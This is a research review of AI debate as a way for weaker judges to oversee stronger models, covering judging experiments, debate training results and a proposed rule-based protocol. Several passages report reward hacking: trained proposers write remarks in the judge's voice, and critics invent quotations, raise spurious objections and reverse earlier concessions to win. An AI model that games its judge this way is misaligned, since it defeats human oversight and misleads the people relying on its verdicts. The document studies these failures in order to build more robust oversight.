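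Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* compares debates with different numbers of turns by imitating training without updating any model. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimates the proposer's chance of being right at the end of each resulting debate. From these estimates, the researchers can calculate what would happen if the proposer and critic each chose the most effective of several responses at every turn. This takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model and costs about $500 per question, so the main experiment has only 28 questions.

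On the coding questions, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic removed this problem, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on logic puzzles, but on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, it lowered the proposer's accuracy while raising its win rate. A rebuttal adds text and gives the proposer the last word, so the order of speakers may have contributed. To test whether longer transcripts explained the gains, the researchers let a proposer without opponents think longer. Debate still did better on coding and logic, but worse on Lean.

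Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference. Unlike Arcadia Alignment, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debates with fixed critics, which do not learn, did no better than training without a critic. They concluded that the proposer and critic have to learn together. The two results need not conflict, because Arcadia Alignment applied less pressure to the proposer than a full training run does, and a learning critic may be necessary only once the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one.

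The researchers had turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. The critics often announced a flaw, realised that it was not one, and went through several more before finding a real error. By then, the researchers say, the judge would be very suspicious of the critic. A commitment store would list the false alarms as withdrawn, but the judge would still have to decide how much they count against the remaining objection.

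### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Each participant gave an initial verdict on a claim, discussed it over three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, then gave a final verdict. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

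Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy came mostly from judges with mainstream views, who gained 6.9 points from debate and lost 7.5 from consultancy. Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with consultancy, a difference that was not significant. When judges started with the correct verdict and the consultant argued for the wrong one, half of them changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

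Carro and colleagues asked people about topics such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, on which about half of the participants started with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to 50%. The gain is statistically significant, but the judges were still unreliable after debate.

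AI judges had mixed results. The table covers judges that the researchers had not given any particular belief, except for the human participants in the first row.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
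| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are significant. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could help them little, and a persuasive false argument could mislead them. When the researchers instructed judges to hold either true or false general beliefs, average accuracy before debate was near 50%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about ten points. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and its verdicts followed its assigned belief more often after debate.

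In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, AI judges with human-like profiles were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. The two experiments used different claims, debaters and judges, and Rahman's debaters also had reference sources and took questions. Any of these differences could explain why AI judges did well in one experiment and not in the other.

#### Voting and consensus

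Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges' verdicts. With human judges, a majority vote after debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

With panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, half of them holding false beliefs on average, the final accuracy was:

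| How the panel decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 55.3% |
| Majority vote | 53.8% |
| Discussion, no need to agree | 50.0% |
| Discussion, consensus required | 44.0% |

The consensus requirement changes an outcome rule but leaves the debates the same. It raised the share of minority judges who changed their answer during discussion from 25.1% to 53.8%. They were mostly deferring to the majority, because in panels of identical models, judges abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In seven-judge panels drawn at random from five different models, wrong minority judges changed their answer 27.8% of the time and correct ones 11.1%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any of the procedures. These results suggest that a designer should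 collect verdicts independently unless the judges are varied, and should not require them to agree. Disagreement Resolution has a similar weakness, since its consultants can agree on a wrong answer.

### Permission to agree, under training

Kenton and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on how rules work once the debaters are learning. Their experiments used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

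| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for true answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by two points, closing about 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with true answers. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, but fell without one. Without the true answers, people cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays accurate even if they train for too long.

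The transcripts show that the critic kept the proposer from writing remarks in the voice of the judge or critic. A proposer trained alone came to do this in about 90% of its solutions before a third of the training was over. Over the same training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Late in debate training, the proposer did not write such remarks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

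A rule that allows a critic to concede honestly will probably have no lasting effect unless the reward also makes conceding worthwhile. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. Another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and both prompts led to the same aggressive, nitpicking style. Its reward was one minus the proposer's, so every concession lowered its own reward.

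In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic against fixed solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect. When its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent. A critic can therefore recognize that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge, in which case the second premise holds but the fourth fails.

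With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the proposer's solution. A program that checks quotations, like the one in the story experiments, could catch these with little computation because the solution is already in the transcript.

The comparison between debate and training alone does not isolate the opponent's effect, because debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, limited the critic's words, and trained the proposer on only half of each batch. Slower learning could delay reward hacking even without an opponent, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak. The word limit was essential, because critics without one had beaten the proposer on almost every problem. The evidence therefore supports this combination of rules and settings, not the presence of a critic alone.

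### What nobody has tested alone

No published experiment appears to have changed a commitment rule, a burden of proof or a relevance rule while keeping everything else the same. A few come close to testing related rules.

The two-turn story experiment varied the standard of proof. Its judges could decline to answer, and the payments at first made answering worthwhile if they were at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this to 75%. These are the results at the final judgement:

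| Arguments shown | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| No | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Yes | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Yes | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

For judges who read arguments, the higher threshold removed about as many wrong answers as correct ones, so it would be worthwhile if a wrong answer did slightly more harm than a correct one did good. For judges without arguments, it removed twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. This may mean that arguments left some judges wrong but only moderately confident, in which case judges need a higher standard of proof in a debate than when working alone. But Parrish and colleagues found that the threshold had no significant effect on accuracy on the questions judges answered. They also raised it partway through the study and reminded judges that it was far better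 to abstain than to be wrong, so practice and the reminder could have contributed to these differences.

Carro and colleagues applied a similar test after the fact. Across their single-judge and group debates, 61.3% of individual verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just over a quarter of the verdicts met it. A high standard of proof can therefore make human verdicts more reliable, but it leaves most questions open.

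Kenton and colleagues let debates end in a draw in preliminary training runs and did no better than without a critic. They do not report enough about those runs to show why. Draws may have weakened the reward for finding the truth by giving both debaters a safe result.

Letting the judge ask questions is the closest experimenters have come to testing a power to challenge. In preliminary runs, Elasky and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on accuracy, which they say agrees with Khan and colleagues' results. But a judge's question is a weak substitute for a debater's challenge ("why?"), since the judge may not know which premise to doubt and no rule penalises an evasive answer.

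The wording of the judge's instructions may matter as much as any of these rules. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, a simpler judge prompt halved debate's advantage without changing the debaters' moves. Judges' instructions often include a burden of proof, such as the ARC-AGI rule that an answer is incorrect unless the judge can verify it. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of changing only that sentence.

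Commitment rules most clearly merit a direct test, because they could expose the critic's last-minute reversals in the training runs that Wells and colleagues describe in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. They suggest a large penalty for a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, which would place a burden of proof on the critic. They have not yet reported whether the penalty works.

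## A debate protocol built from dialogue rules

To penalise a critic for spurious objections, someone has to identify which sentences are objections, what each one targets and whether the proposer answered it. Dialogue games define these things exactly, but only for symbolic moves such as "why φ". Researchers have tried several ways to get language models to follow the same rules in ordinary prose.

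### Holding a language model to the rules

The strictest way is to take the choice of move away from the model. Snaith and Wells (2024), in *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a dialogue game fixes which moves are legal but not what they contain, while a language model writes fluent text without regard to legality. Their software, PrEFACE, connects the two:

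1. A program that runs the dialogue game lists the legal moves.
2. For each move, PrEFACE writes a prompt containing the topic, the speaker's side, the relevant earlier statements and a sentence with a gap in it.
3. The language model fills the gap.
4. The software agent picks one of the completed moves.

In Snaith and Wells's example, the sentence is "We should take climate change seriously because …", and the model completes it by saying that ignoring climate change would have devastating consequences. The move always has a legal form, but its content may be false or irrelevant. Snaith and Wells leave checking the content to future work and report no experiments.

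A designer can also put the rules in the model's prompt, as de Wynter and Yuan did in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026). They used an educational debate game derived from Mackenzie's, with assertions, questions, challenges, withdrawals and demands to resolve a contradiction. In early tests, the model sometimes challenged every statement its opponent made, and the original rules did not cover concession well enough. De Wynter and Yuan therefore limited the number of questions and added rules for conceding. Nobody had trained this model to win, so excessive challenging can occur without self-play.

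The 2025 version of de Wynter and Yuan's study covers 51 debates. People argued against ordinary ChatGPT in 10 and against GPT-4 Turbo with the rules in 28. In the other 13, both debaters were models with the rules. People rated the model with rules 3.8 out of 5 for persuasiveness and ChatGPT 3.1. They conceded to the model with rules in 10 of 28 debates, but only 11% said they had changed their position, so some people apparently conceded without being persuaded. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the prompt also made the model write down its own strategy and its opponent's before each reply.

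De Wynter and Yuan then had four other models and five professional annotators assess the transcripts. Both groups assessed whether each argument had reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and consistent, how strong the argument was, and who won.

| | Annotators | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators on arguments (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.86 | about 0.3 at best, averaged over the questions |
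| Chose the second debater, usually an AI, as winner | 37% | 62% |
| Declared a draw | 24% | 0–4% |
| Chose the winner their own scores implied | 73% | 55% |

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that language models can debate persuasively without understanding the dialogue. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models tested for understanding were not the ones that had debated. The annotators also agreed only moderately about who won (0.41), so a model that disagreed with them about the winner was not clearly wrong, and all the models are now old. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that a model that argues well under a set of rules can also referee a debate under those rules.

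PERSUASIO, which classifies each sentence after the debater writes it, produced a similar contrast. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* reports 192 debates about British politics between 13 people and nine AI systems. When crowdworkers compared excerpts for persuasiveness, the AI systems took the top nine places. In the ranking by wins under Prakken's rules, a person came first and people held five of the top ten places.

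The study presents this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing logically. But a debater in PERSUASIO loses only by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing its own, and each AI debater decides for itself whether it has done either. The ranking by wins may therefore reflect reluctance to concede as much as logical strength, a bias the study acknowledges.

Debaters can also label their own moves. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) proposes a protocol for medical questions in which agents fill in separate fields for a claim, the ground for it and their stance towards another agent's claim. An agent that disagrees must give a ground of its own.

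These systems all use untrained debaters. In one of their training experiments, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. That is reassuring in this case, but it also suggests that debaters will follow a rule in the prompt only while doing so earns reward, so a program or the reward has to enforce any rule meant to last.

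### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol is an untested illustration that combines rules from the earlier sections. It is meant for problems with a definite answer and has a proposer, a critic, a judge, and a program that keeps the record. Debaters label their own moves.

1. **Opening.** The proposer claims an answer and supports it in numbered steps, stating which earlier steps each one uses.
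2. **Stance.** The critic accepts or disputes the answer. If it accepts, the debate ends and the answer stands. If it disputes the answer, it marks each step as accepted or open.
3. **Challenges.** The critic can make up to three challenges, one at a time, each aimed at a particular step. A challenge is either "why?" or an objection with a reason.
4. **Replies.** After each challenge, the proposer gives reasons or retracts the step. It may replace a retracted step but may not change its answer.
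5. **Final statements.** Both debaters write up to 50 words at the same time. They may not raise new arguments, except that the critic may respond to the proposer's last reply.

The program adds every claim and acceptance to the speaker's commitment store. Debaters can withdraw any statement, but it stays visible. Silence does not count as agreement. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), participants do implicitly agree to whatever nobody has challenged by the end, but that rule suits cooperating experts better than rivals.

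The proposer must support any open step on request, and the critic must support its objections. To attack a step it has already accepted, the critic must withdraw its acceptance and give a reason, not just ask "why?"

A challenge is relevant only if its success would leave the answer unsupported. The proposer may therefore offer only one line of argument at a time. If it offered two independent ones, each would support the answer while the critic attacked the other, and no challenge would be relevant. Retractions and concessions are always legal.

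The judge rules on each challenge separately. If the critic asked "why?", the judge decides whether the proposer gave adequate support. If the critic raised an objection, the judge decides whether the critic established it despite the proposer's reply. If the judge can't tell, the party with the burden of proof loses the point. The program then works out which steps stand and accepts the answer if its argument survives, so a correct answer with a faulty argument can lose.

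The rewards always add up to 1. Here k is the number of challenges that fail.

| Result | Proposer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts the answer at the start | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answer stands after challenges | 1 + 0.1k | −0.1k |
| Answer falls | 0.1k | 1 − 0.1k |

Suppose the critic has one possible objection, which the judge will accept with probability q. Raising it gives the critic an expected reward of q − 0.1(1 − q), or 1.1q − 0.1. Conceding gives 0.2, which is better if q is below about 27%. So the critic has a reason to concede a correct answer only if the judge would reject its most persuasive false objection more than about 73% of the time.

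The same threshold applies when the answer is wrong. If the judge would recognise the error less than 27% of the time, the critic does better by accepting the answer. Increasing the reward for accepting to 0.4 would raise the threshold to 45%, which would prevent more false objections but also leave more errors unchallenged.

The proposer's rewards are also flawed because they encourage it to make correct solutions look suspicious. It gets 0.8 if the critic accepts its answer and 1.1 if the answer survives one challenge. Giving the proposer 1 in both cases would remove this incentive, but the debaters' rewards would no longer add up to a constant, and the debaters might find ways to gain by colluding.

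### One problem, two critics

The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4, 6 or both. The correct answer is 33. In the first debate, the proposer gives a wrong answer and the critic finds the mistake.

| Move | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The answer is 37. (1) 25 numbers are divisible by 4. (2) 16 are divisible by 6. (3) 4 are divisible by both, since these are the multiples of 24. (4) 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. | Proposer is committed to every step |
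| C2 | I dispute the answer. I accept steps 1 and 2. | Steps 3 and 4 are open |
| C3 | Objection to step 3: 12 is divisible by both but is not a multiple of 24. | Relevant, because step 4 uses step 3 |
| P4 | I retract step 3. | Step 4 and the answer lose their support |

The proposer can't repair the argument, because the right count of 8 leads to a different answer, 33. The critic scores 1 and the proposer 0.

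A proposer trained to win would probably not retract. It might reply that by "divisible by both" it meant divisible by 4 × 6, so 12 doesn't count. The program cannot detect this change of meaning, so the judge would have to notice that step 4 needs to subtract every number counted twice, including 12.

In the second debate, the proposer is right. The critic accepts the crucial step and later argues against it, much as critics did in the training runs by Lennie Wells and colleagues.

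| Move | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The answer is 33. (1) 25 numbers are divisible by 4. (2) 16 are divisible by 6. (3) 8 are divisible by both, since these are the multiples of 12. (4) 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. | Proposer is committed to every step |
| C2 | I dispute the answer. I accept steps 2 and 3. | Steps 1 and 4 are open |
| C3 | Why step 1? | Proposer must support it |
| P4 | Every fourth number is divisible by 4, and 100 ÷ 4 = 25. | Step 1 has support |
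| C5 | I no longer accept step 3. A number divisible by 4 and by 6 must be divisible by 24, so there are only 4. | Program marks the reversal, and the critic has the burden |
| P6 | 12 is divisible by both but not by 24. | Critic's reason has a counterexample |
| C7 | This solution is fatally flawed. It never even proves step 2. | Attack on step 2 is new, so it doesn't count |
| P7 | The number 12 refutes the objection to step 3. | – |

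C7 and P7 are the simultaneous final statements. The judge finds that the proposer supported step 1 and that the critic did not establish its objection to step 3. The answer stands, the proposer scores 1.2 and the critic scores −0.2. The critic would have scored 0.2 by accepting the answer at the start. But if the judge had believed the objection, the critic would have scored 0.9, so the rewards discourage false objections only when the judge can recognise them.

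| Rule | What it catches | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment record | The critic accepted step 3 before attacking it | Whether the critic had a good reason to change |
| Burden on the critic | The critic has to give a reason, which the proposer can refute | Whether 12 really is a counterexample |
| Relevance | Complaints about remarks that the answer doesn't depend on | Whether the proposer listed the dependencies correctly |
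| No new arguments | The late attack on step 2 | Whether an argument is new or restates an old one |

An objection can be right even if the critic reversed its position to make it. If the critic in the first debate had accepted step 3 and only later thought of 12, the program would have marked the same kind of reversal, but the objection would still have been right. The rule therefore requires the critic to explain its change of mind but does not reject the objection. A weak judge might treat the mark as proof of dishonesty and accept a wrong answer.

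Any judge can check whether 12 is divisible by 4, 6 and 24. On a harder problem, the sound objection and the unfounded one could look alike, since in both debates the critic gives one short reason for rejecting step 3.

### Rules from competitive debate

American policy debate, a format for school and university teams, has rules against last-minute attacks. Each speaker gives a constructive speech, which sets out arguments, and later a shorter rebuttal. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends two of the format's rules for AI debate. The first bars speakers from raising new arguments in rebuttals. The second changes the speaking order before the rebuttals, so that the affirmative side, which has the burden of proof, speaks both first and last.

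In a proposer-critic debate, giving the proposer the last word would shift an advantage from the critic to the proposer. That could be worse when the judge already tends to trust the proposer. Simultaneous final statements favour neither side, but on their own they still let both debaters save arguments for the end.

Ethan Elasky, who worked on *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggests in the comments on the post combining simultaneous speeches with a stricter rule, under which each side sets out its whole case at the start and any later argument must respond directly to something new. A critic then can't wait until its last speech to reveal an error it could have pointed out earlier. The illustrative protocol has a looser rule that lets the critic raise new objections until its challenges run out.

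The ban also excludes true objections that come too late. If a critic first notices a real error while writing its final statement, a wrong answer is accepted. This seems acceptable in training, where the critic can learn to look for errors earlier. Someone using a single debate to make an important decision might prefer to reopen the debate, for example through recursion payments.

Separate stages for arguments and rebuttals do not stop rhetoric from influencing verdicts. Liu and colleagues modelled their detective-story debates partly on two competitive formats, Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas, and altered speeches still shifted the verdicts. They did not test debates without these stages, so the stages may have reduced the effect.

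### Objections to adding rules

Elasky and David Africa, another commenter on the post, are former competitive debaters who have experimented with AI debate. They doubt that borrowing more rules from human debate would help much, and expect human debate to be more useful as a guide to how AI debate could fail.

They argue that human debate formats degenerate under pressure to win. Many policy debaters read aloud at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. Africa describes debaters who misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them. According to Elasky, the most competitive formats have almost no rules left beyond two sides, fixed speech times and an announced topic, which debaters often don't discuss.

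The post's author accepts that the arguments in policy debate are ridiculous, but replies that such failures can be a reason to refine the rules rather than return to simpler ones. Elasky's list suggests which refinements might last. Anyone with a clock can enforce speech times, but only a judge can decide whether a speech is on topic, and debaters learned to avoid the topic. In the illustrative protocol, a program can enforce the limit on challenges, the word limit and the marking of reversals. The ban on new arguments depends on someone's judgement, so it is probably the rule most likely to erode.

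Africa also warns that extra roles and rules could weaken self-play and make a protocol harder to analyse in theory, so they would need a strong justification. Proposer-critic debate is already asymmetric, and Kenton and colleagues successfully trained one model in both roles. But the illustrative protocol would also require the model to learn when to accept an answer, which steps to leave open and how to use a limited number of challenges. Africa suggests comparing it with a simpler protocol.

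Elasky's objection from complexity theory applies to any rule that makes debaters set out their whole case at the start. The case must then be short enough to write down, which limits debate to problems in MA, the class of problems for which a checker using random numbers can test a single written proof in polynomial time. The 2018 game, which needs no fully written case, can handle problems in PSPACE.

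The illustrative protocol is less restrictive, because the proposer can introduce new steps when it answers a challenge, and the critic can then challenge those steps. But with three challenges, the debate can go at most three levels deep. That may be enough for an ordinary proof or a short program, where the whole argument fits on a few pages. Elasky adds that Barnes expected that people might at first use debates with fully written cases in practice.

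Sorting text into moves is also error-prone. PERSUASIO's developers tested three models on 60 labelled sentences and got average F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The models often confused "why", which demands a justification, with a neutral question. Leaving out the "why" sentences raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.77. Newer models would probably do better.

Asking debaters to label their own moves avoids some of these errors but lets them mislabel moves deliberately. A critic could write "Why does the proposer ignore the obvious error in step 3?" and label it a "why" move to avoid supporting the accusation. The judge should therefore see the text as well as the label. A wrong label does more harm when it can end the debate, as a concession can, than when it only determines who must give reasons, so a program could ask a debater to confirm a concession before recording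 it.

### Testing one rule at a time

Most of these disagreements are about the effect of a particular rule, which an experiment can measure. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) notes that studies of multi-agent debate typically keep the protocol fixed while the models vary, which makes it hard to separate the protocol's effects from the models'. The study instead compares protocols that differ in how much of the earlier discussion each agent sees. Arcadia Alignment made an even narrower comparison by adding one turn at a time.

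Dialogue rules need the same kind of test. Researchers would run the full protocol and then remove one rule at a time, keeping the models, problems, judge and word limits the same. The problems need known answers so that researchers can tell sound objections from unfounded ones.

| Rule | Version without it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment record | Judge sees no list of what each side accepted or withdrew | How often the judge believes sound and unfounded attacks on accepted steps |
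| Burden on the critic | Critic may object without giving a reason | Correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted |
| Relevance | Critic may challenge any sentence | Challenges used on points that cannot change the result |
| No new arguments | Final statements are unrestricted | How many objections first appear there, and how many are sound |
| Reward for accepting | Critic scores 0 for accepting | How often the critic accepts correct and wrong answers late in training |

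Researchers could first test the commitment record without running new debates. They could have the judge assess finished debates in two separate sessions, once with the record and once without it. The debates would be identical, so any consistent difference in the verdicts would come from the record. This test would not show how debaters adapt when they know the judge will see the record.

Using the same problems for both versions also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a rule raises the share of correct verdicts from 70% to 75% by changing 10% of verdicts from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. About 470 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With different problems for each version, the same chance would require about 1,250 problems per version.

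Those figures apply to debaters that are not learning. If the debaters are being trained, each version needs several training runs, because even thousands of problems from one run cannot show whether a second run would turn out the same way. The researchers would also have to choose when to compare the versions. Kenton and colleagues checked their debaters' progress by playing them against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%. A comparison before those points could favour whichever version the model learns faster. Training should continue well beyond them, because a model may take longer to find the gaps in a rule than to learn the rule.

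Some rules may only work together, such as simultaneous final statements and the ban on new arguments, so researchers should also test removing both at once.
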